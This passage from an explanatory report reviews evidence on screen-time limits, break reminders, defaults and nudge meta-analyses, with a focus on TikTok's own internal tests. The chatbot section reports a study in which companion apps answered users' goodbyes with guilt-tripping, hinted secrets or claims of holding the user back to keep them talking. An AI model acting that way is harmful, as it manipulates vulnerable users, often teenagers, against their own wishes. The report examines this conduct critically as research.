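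A rough calculation shows that few teenagers can have stopped at the limit. TikTok knew at the time that about 40% of teenagers spent more than two hours a day on the app. If all of them had stopped after 60 minutes, each would have saved at least an hour, and the average for all teenagers would have fallen by at least 24 minutes, about 16 times the reduction the prompt achieved.

TikTok does not seem to have been aiming for a much larger reduction. An internal presentation from January 2023 listed three measures of success, and none was a cut in teenagers' time on the app. The first was whether press coverage of the tool made people trust TikTok more. TikTok treated time on the app as a "guardrail", a metric that a new feature must not damage too much. Guardrails are routine in product testing, but this one protected the time that the tool was supposed to reduce. TikTok planned to revisit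 the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes, which was seven times the actual fall.

TikTok's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. As plaintiffs, the states have every reason to choose the most damaging passages. But selective quotation explains an embarrassing remark better than it explains the result of an experiment, and TikTok has not published a different result. No court has yet tested the states' claims at trial, though in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to treat TikTok as immune from that state's claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts’ Addiction Claims* (2026).

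### TikTok's other tools

The limit was one of several tools, and the others did no better in the company's own assessments. One was a dashboard that shows users how long they have spent on the app. The staff who sought approval for it in 2021 expected little effect because it was "only improving awareness and is not an intervention". They also had instructions to keep any fall in minors' use below 5%. A test then found no effect on minors. Weekly updates on screen time also made no significant difference, even to people who had chosen to receive them.

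TikTok shows "Take a Break" videos in the feed after a long session. Its researchers found that the videos looked too much like the rest of the feed, so people swiped past them. The Kentucky Attorney General (2024) quotes an executive who told colleagues that the videos made a good talking point but were "not altogether effective".

Some tools failed because hardly anyone used them. Family Pairing lets parents link their account to a teenager's and set a limit, but TikTok's research found that families did not know it existed. Staff complained that the time tools were behind a "somewhat hidden series of menus". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Statutory Relief* (2026) says that "a tiny percent" of users use such tools, but its public text gives no exact figure.

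Low uptake cannot explain the result for the 60-minute prompt, which was on by default. Users told TikTok's researchers that harder passcodes, a wait before they could return, and stricter controls would have made it stronger. In the trial by Allcott and his co-authors, adults who set their own limits, and could change them only from the next day, cut their use by 16%. Those adults had agreed to take part in a study and had help setting the limits, so design does not explain the whole gap between 16% and 1.4%. But a wait was an obvious thing for TikTok to try, and its owner already used one in Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. Douyin limits some minors to 40 minutes a day and can impose a five-second pause between videos on people who have watched for too long. TikTok's internal documents say Douyin's restrictions helped teenagers and excessive users "control extreme usage", but the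 complaints give no figures for this.

A guide for parents by TikTok (2025) describes another prompt. Teenagers who opt out of the 60-minute default and then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day see a suggestion to set a limit. The average teenager in the 2023 test would have passed that threshold.

The defaults also protect only the children whom TikTok recognises as children. The campaign group People vs Big Tech makes this point about the limit in its *Briefing*, and objects that the limit leaves children to restrain themselves. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025) makes the same objection, and describes a young activist in Kenya who was trying to limit his use to four hours a day.

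Reminders and daily limits may lead some TikTok users to spend more time on the app, according to a study of users' daily activity by marketing researchers Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan (University of Mississippi, *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage*, 2025). One possible reason is that a person who learns she has used only 40 of her 60 minutes treats the remaining 20 as an allowance. But heavy users are also more likely to turn reminders on, which alone could make reminders look harmful in any comparison that did not assign them at random. TikTok's own test suggests that reminders reduce time on the app very slightly on average, though some teenagers could still have spent more.

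### Instagram's reminders and the EU risk reports

Instagram introduced a "Take a Break" reminder in December 2021. Users who turned it on could choose to be reminded to stop after 10, 20 or 30 minutes of continuous scrolling. Instagram's owner, Meta, announced that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminder in early tests had kept it on. That figure leaves out everyone who never set the reminder, and people who ignore a reminder have little reason to turn it off. A few months later, Instagram raised the shortest daily time limit available to users from 10 minutes to 30.

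In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers into "Teen Accounts", which by default are private, remind teenagers to leave after an hour each day, and mute notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the 97% reflects this requirement as well as the default. The figure also doesn't measure time spent, since a teenager who dismisses the one-hour reminder every evening still counts as having kept it.

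A group of researchers and campaigners led by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers in 2025 and judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. Most of the tools concern unwanted contact and harmful content, so the report is only indirect evidence about overuse. But it shows that a platform's announcement of a tool is poor evidence that the tool works.

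The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their risk assessments every year, which gives companies an opportunity to publish better information. Isola compared the reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok produced from 2023 to 2025. Facebook and Instagram did not treat attention-capturing design as a separate risk. Meta explained that every kind of risk could affect health, so it considered health effects when scoring the severity of each one. Their reports contained no dedicated analysis of features that prolong use, and no specific measures against compulsive use, such as tools for managing screen time. Omitting these tools was strange, since Instagram had them and Meta was advertising them.

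TikTok's first report listed ten risks, none of them about excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the European Commission opened an investigation into its design, TikTok added a category covering "online well-being". In 2025 it renamed the category and added some specialist teams, but otherwise hardly changed the measures.

The 2024 report included the 60-minute default for minors among its measures. By then, TikTok had known for about a year that the prompt reduced teenagers' use by a minute and a half a day in its own test. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in *Addictive design on online platforms* that the Commission has since taken the preliminary view that TikTok needs effective screen-time breaks. If a risk report lists tools without their measured effects, a company can get credit for a tool it knows is weak.

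### Prompts before sharing

Prompts that appear just before an action have a better record than reminders about time. In June 2020 Twitter began asking some users who were about to share an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. In September it announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before sharing it had risen by 33%. Some then decided not to share. Twitter didn't publish the underlying rates, so the 40% could be a rise from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. The figures also don't show whether people read the articles they opened.

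TikTok also labelled videos containing claims that fact-checkers could not verify, and required anyone who tried to share one to confirm the choice. In a randomised test published in 2021, this reduced sharing of such videos by 24%. That is much larger than the 1.4% effect TikTok found for its time prompt, although the two prompts were similarly strong. The share prompt gave people new information about the video, and they could act on it by pressing "cancel" once. The time prompt told teenagers something many of them already knew, and acting on it meant watching no more videos that evening.

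Changing a default can also reduce sharing. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter changed its retweet button to first open a box inviting users to add a comment. They could leave the box empty and share the post as before. Twitter reported that sharing, with and without comments, fell by 20% overall. But 45% of the added comments were a single word. Twitter had wanted people to add thoughtful context, so it restored the old button in December, after about two months. The company could choose to judge the change by the quality of the comments, but someone worried about rapid, careless sharing would have called it a success.

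### The feed without profiling

Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. On TikTok, users who choose this version see videos popular in their region or worldwide. On Facebook and Instagram, they can see posts from accounts they follow in chronological order.

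The law does not require companies to publish how many people choose these feeds, and reliable figures are scarce. Low uptake would also be hard to interpret, because users have to find the option and Instagram returned to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent for users in the Netherlands.

Chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram in an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta around the 2020 US election and published in 2023. From a sample of more than 20,000 users on each platform, they randomly chose some to have a chronological feed for three months. People with the usual ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group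 (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram the reduction was about a tenth, and users moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube.

These are large effects for a single setting, and they fit the view that ranking is a large part of what holds users' attention. But the participants had consented to a study and did not choose their own feed. If only 1% of users found the setting and each spent a fifth less time on the platform, total use would fall by 0.2%.

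### Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

Privacy choices are a better-measured example of how much an option's placement matters. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the consent notice on a German shopping website and recorded what more than 80,000 visitors did. Visitors were more likely to accept tracking when given a yes-or-no choice than when asked to choose by category or company. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party tracking if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately.

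*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, found that moving the "reject all" button from the first screen of a consent notice to the second raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a strip at the edge of the page or a box that blocked it. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but each participant saw many websites, and the effect of moving the button was large.

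Moving a button on a consent notice does not change anyone's opinion of tracking. Many visitors want to read the page and press whichever button gets them there fastest, so the consent rate mostly reflects the design of the notice. Similarly, the share of users who leave autoplay on mostly reflects the default setting.

A change Apple made to the iPhone allows a much larger comparison, although Apple did not intend it as an experiment. iPhone owners had long been able to limit tracking across apps through a switch in the settings menu, and industry estimates suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of them had done so. In April 2021, Apple began requiring each app to ask permission to "track" the user's activity across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt with two buttons of equal size, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".

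Two weeks later the analytics firm Flurry reported that 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide had allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, another measurement firm, later reported 46%. Most of the gap arises because Flurry's early rate included people whose apps had not yet asked them, while AppsFlyer counted only people who saw the prompt. Even by AppsFlyer's figure, most people refused when asked directly, whereas most had left tracking on when they had to find a switch to refuse. The wording probably contributed too, since "track" sounds worse than "personalise", but Apple changed the wording and placement together, so nobody can separate their effects.

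Apple's tracking prompt has no comparison group, because every updated phone received it, but the shift was so large and sudden that one is hardly needed. The prompt also cost Apple little, since Apple earns most of its money from devices and has its own advertising business. Meta, by contrast, expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Apple's prompt did not have to satisfy a guardrail on time spent, as TikTok's time limit did. Phone makers could in principle do the same for attention, for instance by requiring each app to ask once whether it may send notifications at night. Regulators would have to watch for self-interest there too, since France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it had applied the tracking prompt.

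### Break reminders in chatbots

AI chatbots hold attention through conversation rather than a feed, and companion apps, in which the chatbot plays a friend or partner, are built around long conversations. In late 2024 Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, began notifying users after an hour in a session. In August 2025 OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT for long sessions. OpenAI said it would adjust when and how they appear, but it has not published their effect on how long people stay.

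California now requires such reminders by law. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to software. The reminders must be on by default and appear at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. That interval is long enough that a teenager who talks to a companion for an hour at lunch, an hour after school and an hour in bed might never see one, depending on how the operator decides that a conversation has ended. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage use, but legislators removed that part.

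A reminder works only if the user then leaves, and some companion apps try to stop users from leaving when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave to users' goodbyes. Roughly four in ten replies pressed the user to stay. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo, some ignored the goodbye, and a few described physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, did none of this, so the technology does not make such behaviour unavoidable.

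In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people who received the most effective of these replies sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as people who received a neutral reply. The ratio is this high partly because few people write anything after a neutral reply. People stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment, and some wrote back only to be polite and repeat that they had to go. Manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good. This resembles the model in Kleinberg et al., where engagement rises until the user quits.

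When a teenager sees California's reminder and types "good night", the app's reply may matter more than the reminder did. A rule requiring the app to accept a goodbye would be easy to test, since inspectors could send a thousand goodbyes and read the replies.

No published evidence shows that a break reminder built into a major platform or chatbot substantially reduces use. The best measurement is still TikTok's, which found a reduction of a minute and a half. Reminders reduced use more in a few trials with volunteers, so they may work for people who already want to cut down.

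### Who holds the figures

Companies have the data to settle most of these questions. They can assign a reminder to a million randomly chosen users, record every session for months, and check whether people return later the same night. But unless they ask users, they can't tell whether someone moved to a rival's app, slept longer or was glad to have stopped.

The public sees only a small and lopsided part of the evidence on these tools. Companies announce favourable numbers, such as Twitter's 40% and Meta's 97%, without the details needed to check them. Unfavourable numbers tend to emerge under legal compulsion or by accident. Allyn (2024) explained on NPR that 14 attorneys general had used subpoenas to obtain TikTok's internal studies, and that Kentucky's office then published the secret passages through "a huge mistake". A judge sealed the complaint at state officials' request. Without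 that mistake, the public would know that the time limit had a negligible effect, but not that it was 1.5 minutes.

Academic partnerships help, but companies decide who takes part. Michael Wagner, whom Meta's academic partners appointed to observe their 2020 election studies, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Since October 2025, approved researchers can also use European law to request unpublished data, including A/B test results, from the largest platforms when studying the risks those platforms' services create.

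When companies release figures, many compare use before and after a change, which can easily mislead. Suppose an app introduces a reminder on 1 September and teenagers' use falls from 110 minutes a day in August to 100. The company could announce a 9% reduction. But school has also restarted, and if use in a random group without the reminder fell from 110 minutes to 101, the reminder reduced use by only one minute a day. A before-and-after comparison can also hide a real effect. If an app is growing quickly, use may rise even after a reminder that works, because it would have risen more without one.

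Counting how people respond to a prompt can exaggerate its effect. Twitter tested a message asking people to reconsider a reply that its software judged offensive, and Matthew Katsaros and colleagues published the results in 2022. Of the people who saw the message, 9% deleted the reply and 22% rewrote it. But those who saw the message posted only 6% fewer offensive tweets than a random group who did not.

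## Reviews and meta-analyses: how large the effects are at scale

Adults who set their own limits in the trial by Allcott and his co-authors cut their use by 16%, while TikTok's prompt cut teenagers' use by 1.4%. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, might show which figure is the exception. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the average effect of nudges in general is moderate or close to zero. Most of the studies in dispute concern food, health, energy and money. The dispute also applies to online services, where there are fewer studies and many have the same weaknesses.

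### How a meta-analysis reaches one number

Studies of saving, salad and screen time have no unit in common, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into an effect size. A common choice is Cohen's d:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation of daily viewing time between people is 40 minutes, a d of 0.43 is a difference of about 17 minutes a day, and a d of 0.04 is less than two minutes.

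Reviewers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Suppose a small trial finds an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and a large one finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. If both measure the same underlying effect, each is weighted by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The weights are 25 and 400, and the average is 0.12.

But a default and a poster are unlikely to have the same effect, so analysts usually allow the true effects to differ. They add the variance of the true effects to each trial's squared standard error before calculating the weights. With a variance of 0.23, the weights become 3.7 and 4.3, so the small trial counts almost as much as the large one and the average rises to 0.29.

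Publication bias is more damaging when trials are small, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large. Imagine that many laboratories test a nudge that has no effect, each with 50 people in the treated group and 50 in the control group. By chance, about one trial in forty will show a significant benefit, which requires a d above 0.39 with groups of this size. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 0.47.

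### The dispute over nudges in general

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined about 450 effect sizes from more than 200 studies, with over 2.1 million participants. The average effect size was 0.45, which fell to 0.43 after they corrected their data, including some effect sizes that a blogger had reported to them as problematic (erikgahner.dk, *How effective is nudging? #3*).

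Mertens and her co-authors sorted the nudges into three types. "Information" covers labels and comparisons with other people, "structure" covers defaults and the arrangement of options, and "assistance" covers reminders and commitment devices. Structure nudges had the largest effects. The results varied so much that the researchers expected about 15% of interventions to backfire.

They also saw signs of publication bias, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. In the corrected data, the average effect fell to 0.31 if they assumed moderate bias and to 0.08 if they assumed severe bias. They thought the pattern of results only partly supported the severe assumption, and kept the average without a bias adjustment as their headline result.

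In July 2022 the same journal published three critical letters. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined many models of how publication bias might arise, giving the most weight to those that best predict the data. This reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. In the third letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich argued that low and negative effects were missing from the data.

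Maier and colleagues also corrected each type of nudge separately, once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study:

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

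A break reminder counts as assistance, and turning autoplay off by default counts as structure. The corrected figures therefore give little support to reminders. Defaults may work, but the figures don't establish that they do, because the plausible range for structure is 0 to 0.43 with all the results and 0 to 0.49 with the most precise ones.

The letter's title overstates its results. Maier and colleagues compared how well the data fit an average effect of zero and a nonzero one. For information nudges, zero fitted 34 times better. For all nudges together, the two fitted about equally well, and with only the most precise results, the data favoured a nonzero average by about three to one. The researchers also acknowledged that some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

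Mertens and her co-authors replied to the letters in a piece subtitled *The present and future of choice architecture research*, which put more weight on when interventions work than on their average effect. Szaszi and his co-authors had asked for the same change of emphasis, and saw no reason to expect large, consistent effects from nudges, with a few exceptions such as defaults.

In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* reopened the question by criticising both sides. In the data, 91% of the effects are positive. The corrections for publication bias assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an estimated centre near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little, a few may do a lot and hardly any may backfire. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

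That objection is sound, but the figure offered in place of the average is less useful. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects average 0.44 even in a model where the overall average is near zero. But the average of the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero depends on how wide the curve is. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be about 0.40, even though half of all nudges would backfire. A government could expect a benefit of that size only if it knew beforehand which nudges would have positive effects.

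### What goes into the average

On their blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn looked up some of the studies behind the number. They picked the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among food nudges (*Meaningless Means #1*, 2022).

The largest effect for reminders came from a trial relevant to late-night phone use. Researchers sent some of 46 high school students two text messages a day about going to bed on time, and used monitors to record the students' sleep. The messages had no significant effect on the whole group. They lengthened sleep among the 20 white students (d = 1.18), and only that result entered the meta-analysis. Mertens and her co-authors said they had asked for the other students' results and received no answer.

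The largest food effect, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where some customers were served pasta portions 50% larger than usual and ate more. Barbara Rolls, whose laboratory ran the study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudge. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The researchers had expected this to put diners off those dishes, so the result could just as well have counted as +0.24. The average of the two effects, 1.42, would be a poor prediction of either.

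Maier and his co-authors addressed the criticism in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, calling variation between studies an important issue. But that variation does not justify the original average of 0.43. Simmons and his co-authors consider that average and the corrected ones equally meaningless, and recommend reading the studies closest to the measure being considered.

An average is more informative when the question is narrower. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) examined only climate-related behaviour and interventions without payments. They found no evidence of an effect after correcting for publication bias. Bartoš helped develop the correction used in 2022 and also co-authored this analysis, so it is not a fully independent check.

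Average effects can hide differences between people as well as between nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. A pause before a video app opens should then have more effect on someone who wants to stop than on someone who doesn't. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, found that a wide variety of nudges had more effect on consumers with lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject and weaker numerical skills. This is a reason to favour protective defaults and to worry about the defaults companies choose, since autoplay that is on by default may affect the same people most.

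### Academic trials and government trials

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. They therefore did not have to estimate how many studies were missing. After exclusions, they had 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, which they compared with trials from academic journals.

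In the journals, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, about a sixth as much. (It is a coincidence that TikTok's prompt also has a figure of 1.4. TikTok's is a percentage of viewing time, while the nudge units' is a share of people.)

In DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, the academic sample came from 26 trials with a typical treatment group of 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. A typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, whereas a government trial could detect effects as small as 0.8. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, though with a standard error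 of 1.9.

The final version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or changed how a choice was framed, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. Government trials that involved university researchers produced no larger effects than the others, so academic involvement did not explain the gap.

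In *Meaningless Means #2*, Simmons and his co-authors also object to this academic average because it, too, combines unlike studies. The government average covers a narrower range of trials and leaves none out for being unpublished, so it is a better guide to what a routine message achieves. A break reminder is also a routine message, but it asks people to stop something they are enjoying, whereas a government letter might ask them to fill in a form.

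The 1.4-point estimate is a poor guide to the effect of defaults, because the nudge units could rarely change a default and DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that did. Partly for this reason, they consider the estimate a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do. Even so, forecasters overestimated the effects of the government trials. Their median guess was 4 points, although professional nudge designers guessed 1.95.

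### Reviews of tools against overuse

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Alberto Monge Roffarello and Luigi De Russis found that digital self-control tools, such as timers and blockers, had a small to medium effect on the use of distracting services. They called for studies of long-term effects, which most evaluations had not measured.

The average effect of these tools warrants the same caution as the average for nudges, because the trials are usually small and many of the participants want to cut down. Researchers have also tested only a small selection of the tools in use. In a 2019 review, Ulrik Lyngs and colleagues counted 367 apps and browser extensions for digital self-control, about three-quarters of which worked by blocking or removing distractions.

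Two other reviews, both from 2025, differ on whether using social media less makes people feel better. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten studies, with 4,674 participants, in which people temporarily gave up social media completely. They found no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 randomised trials, including trials in which people only cut down, and found an improvement in wellbeing of about 0.17 standard deviations.

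An effect of 0.17 is small, and the true effect may be smaller, because participants who give something up for a study can guess what the researchers hope to hear. It is still larger than the 0.04 and 0.09 that Allcott and his co-authors measured for limits and payments. Together, the reviews suggest that cutting daily use by a few minutes will not noticeably improve the average person's mood, though they don't rule out better sleep or concentration.

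The Joint Research Centre's November 2026 report covered the effectiveness of policy measures, the business model behind attention-capturing features, and the risks to users' wellbeing. It was meant to give policymakers the latest evidence, including gaps and points of debate. A review like this can help lawmakers compare their options, but it cannot make up for missing trials. For example, no meta-analysis can yet give a reliable estimate of the effect of having autoplay off by default, because the main randomised trial of turning it off had 76 participants.

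### How many studies of boosts there are

Boosts have a large literature on judging content and hardly any on time spent online. In 2024 Kozyreva and an international group of experts published a "toolbox" of interventions against misinformation, drawing on 81 papers. It describes nine types in three groups:

- Nudges are accuracy prompts, friction and messages about social norms.
- Boosts and other educational measures are inoculation, lateral reading and media literacy tips.
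- Refutation, which aims to correct beliefs, consists of debunking, fact-checking labels and labels that rate a source's credibility.

The toolbox does not rank its nine interventions, and a ranking would be hard to defend because the studies measure different outcomes. For example, a debunking study may measure whether people still believe a claim, while a friction study may measure whether they share it. None of the interventions is meant to get people to close the app.

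Enough studies have tested boosts against misinformation to support large meta-analyses. In 2024, Guanxiong Huang and colleagues combined 49 experiments on media literacy, with about 81,000 participants. The average effect was 0.60 overall, 0.27 for belief in misinformation, 0.76 for telling true from false, and 1.04 for sharing. In 2023, Chang Lu and colleagues combined 42 studies of inoculation, with about 42,500 participants. Inoculation reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations but had no significant effect on people's intention to share it.

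The average effect of 1.04 on sharing is hard to believe. In the experiments by Roozenbeek and his co-authors, inoculation videos changed sharing decisions by only 0.10 to 0.22. It would be odd if lessons generally changed what people do much more than what they believe. A few small studies with very large effects could produce such an average, as they did for food nudges. Most experiments also measure only intentions, and do so soon after the lesson.

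For overuse, there is little more than the 70-person trial by Olson and his co-authors, which is not enough for a meta-analysis. There is also little evidence on nudges against overuse, but a company can add to it in a week by testing a new default on a million users. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to test lessons.

### Effect size multiplied by reach

Marteau, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond choice architecture*, point out that changing behaviour across a population depends on an intervention's reach, meaning the proportion of people exposed to it, as well as on its effect size. For a tool that people must choose to install, the calculation is:

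Fall in total use = share who adopt it × share of those who keep it × fall in use among those who keep it

Suppose 5% of users adopt a blocker, half of them keep it, and it cuts use by 20% among those who keep it. Total use then falls by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.5%. A weak default that reaches everyone and cuts average use by 1.4%, as TikTok's prompt did, reduces total use by nearly three times as much.

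The tool catches up if more people adopt it or fewer give up:

| Share of users who adopt the tool | Fall in total use if half keep it | Fall in total use if all keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 14% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

To match the default, the tool would need 14% adoption if half of adopters keep it, or 7% if all do. Improving the tool would be harder, because at 5% adoption with half keeping it, it would have to cut use by 56% among those who keep it.

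A school lesson needs a different calculation, because every pupil attends. The lesson would match the weak default if 7% of pupils acted on it and cut their use by 20%. Nobody knows what share would act on such a lesson months later, and measuring that share would matter more to the case for boosts than another experiment on headlines. A stronger default would be harder to match. If turning off autoplay by default cut viewing by 10% among people who left it off, and half turned it back on, total viewing would fall by 5%.

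These totals are based on the assumption that the people who keep the tool are average users. Imagine 1,000 teenagers who average 100 minutes a day on an app, with 900 using it for 75 minutes and 100 for 325. The weak default removes 1,400 of their 100,000 daily minutes. The 25 teenagers who keep the blocker save 500 minutes in total if they are average users. If all 25 are heavy users, they save 65 minutes each, or 1,625 in total. The blocker then removes more minutes than the default, even though only 5% of teenagers adopt it and the default reaches everyone.

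The default's 1.4% average reduction could likewise come from very different changes. If only the light users responded, each would save about a minute and a half and the heavy users would save nothing. If only the heavy users responded, each would save 14 minutes, which might be worthwhile late at night. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart when a company publishes only the average, though it could easily report the heaviest tenth of users separately.

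Which result matters more depends on whom the policy is for. Wiesboeck and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which nearly 80% of Austrian students aged 15 and 16 felt they spent too much time on social media, far more than the 11% of European adolescents who report problematic use. A default that saves everyone a minute or two hardly helps either group. A blocker that only 25 in 1,000 teenagers keep could help some of the 11% a great deal, but it would not help nearly all of the 80%.

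## Surveys and valuations: what users say they want

Austrian students who felt they spent too much time on social media said so in ESPAD, a European school survey mainly about alcohol and other drugs. They saw social media as a bigger problem than gambling or video games. But only 10% of them showed signs of problematic use, according to Wiesböck and colleagues, so most of the discontent came from students who didn't.

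The size of such figures depends partly on how the question is worded. When the Pew Research Center asked American teenagers in 2024 whether they spent too much time on social media, too little or about the right amount, 45% chose "too much", up from 36% in 2022. Wiesböck and colleagues do not give the wording of the Austrian question. If students were only asked whether they agreed that their use was excessive, more of them probably said yes than if they could have chosen "about right".

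*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several popular platforms had never existed, a stronger wish than wanting to use them less.

### Wanting to cut down and carrying on

Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say. On this view, a woman who opens TikTok every evening wants to open it. Survey respondents can say they want to use the app less without having to do so, and some say it because they think they should.

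A choice shows only what someone prefers among the options available at that moment. A person may turn down another episode on a video app at noon and watch it at midnight, and both choices are sincere. A pupil whose classmates all use an app can only choose between using it and being left out. A survey can ask whether she would rather nobody used it, which she cannot choose on her own.

A stated wish is more convincing when people give something up for it. Adults in the trial by Allcott and his co-authors did this by keeping time limits that nobody paid them to keep. The pupil's wish is harder to test, because she would have to give something up for a change that affects everyone.

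### What students would give up for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues put a price on that wish. In 2023, they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations. The table gives the averages for students who used the platform.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
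|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after researchers have offered other participating students money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave, including her | Would give up $24 | Would give up $6 |

The first and last rows are consistent because they use different starting points. If a student's wellbeing on a campus without TikTok is set at zero, the average user is at −$24 when she and everyone else use it. If she alone left, she would lose another $55 and fall to −$79. She therefore keeps using an app that she would pay to have removed from the whole campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid more, $65 on average, to have the others leave.

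The result for Instagram is weaker. Only 46% of its users preferred a campus-wide break when no money was involved, compared with 60% of TikTok's, and the median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept one. The average valuation is negative because the students who disliked Instagram felt more strongly than those who liked it.

To check that students weren't simply hostile to technology, the researchers asked other students the same questions about map apps. Those students placed a positive value on the apps even when everyone would lose them.

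The two platforms ranked differently on a plain survey question, with 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users saying they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Individual students' answers correlated with their valuations. Still, many TikTok users seem to have wanted a month's break on campus without wanting TikTok to disappear, so the valuations are weak evidence of support for a permanent ban.

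### How the researchers made the answers count

Students had a financial reason to answer the first question honestly. The researchers told them that one student from each university would be chosen at random, and that a computer would then draw a sum of money. Suppose a student says she would leave TikTok for $50. If the computer draws $80, she leaves and receives $80, and if it draws $40, nothing happens. Her answer determines whether she takes the offer, but not how large the offer is. If she asked for $90 instead, she would miss an $80 offer she would have been glad to accept.

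The researchers said they would check profiles and ask for screenshots of app use. Students practised on a ride-sharing app first and could redo any answer that misrepresented them.

The campus-wide question was harder to make credible. Students learned that a campus-wide break might go ahead if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of their university. One randomly chosen student would then decide for everyone, and the others would receive just enough money to make leaving acceptable to them. A student who favoured the break had to say how much money she would turn down to get it. "Paying" $24 meant refusing $24, which may hurt less than handing over her own money. If the deciding student went back to the app early, the break would end for everyone and she would get nothing.

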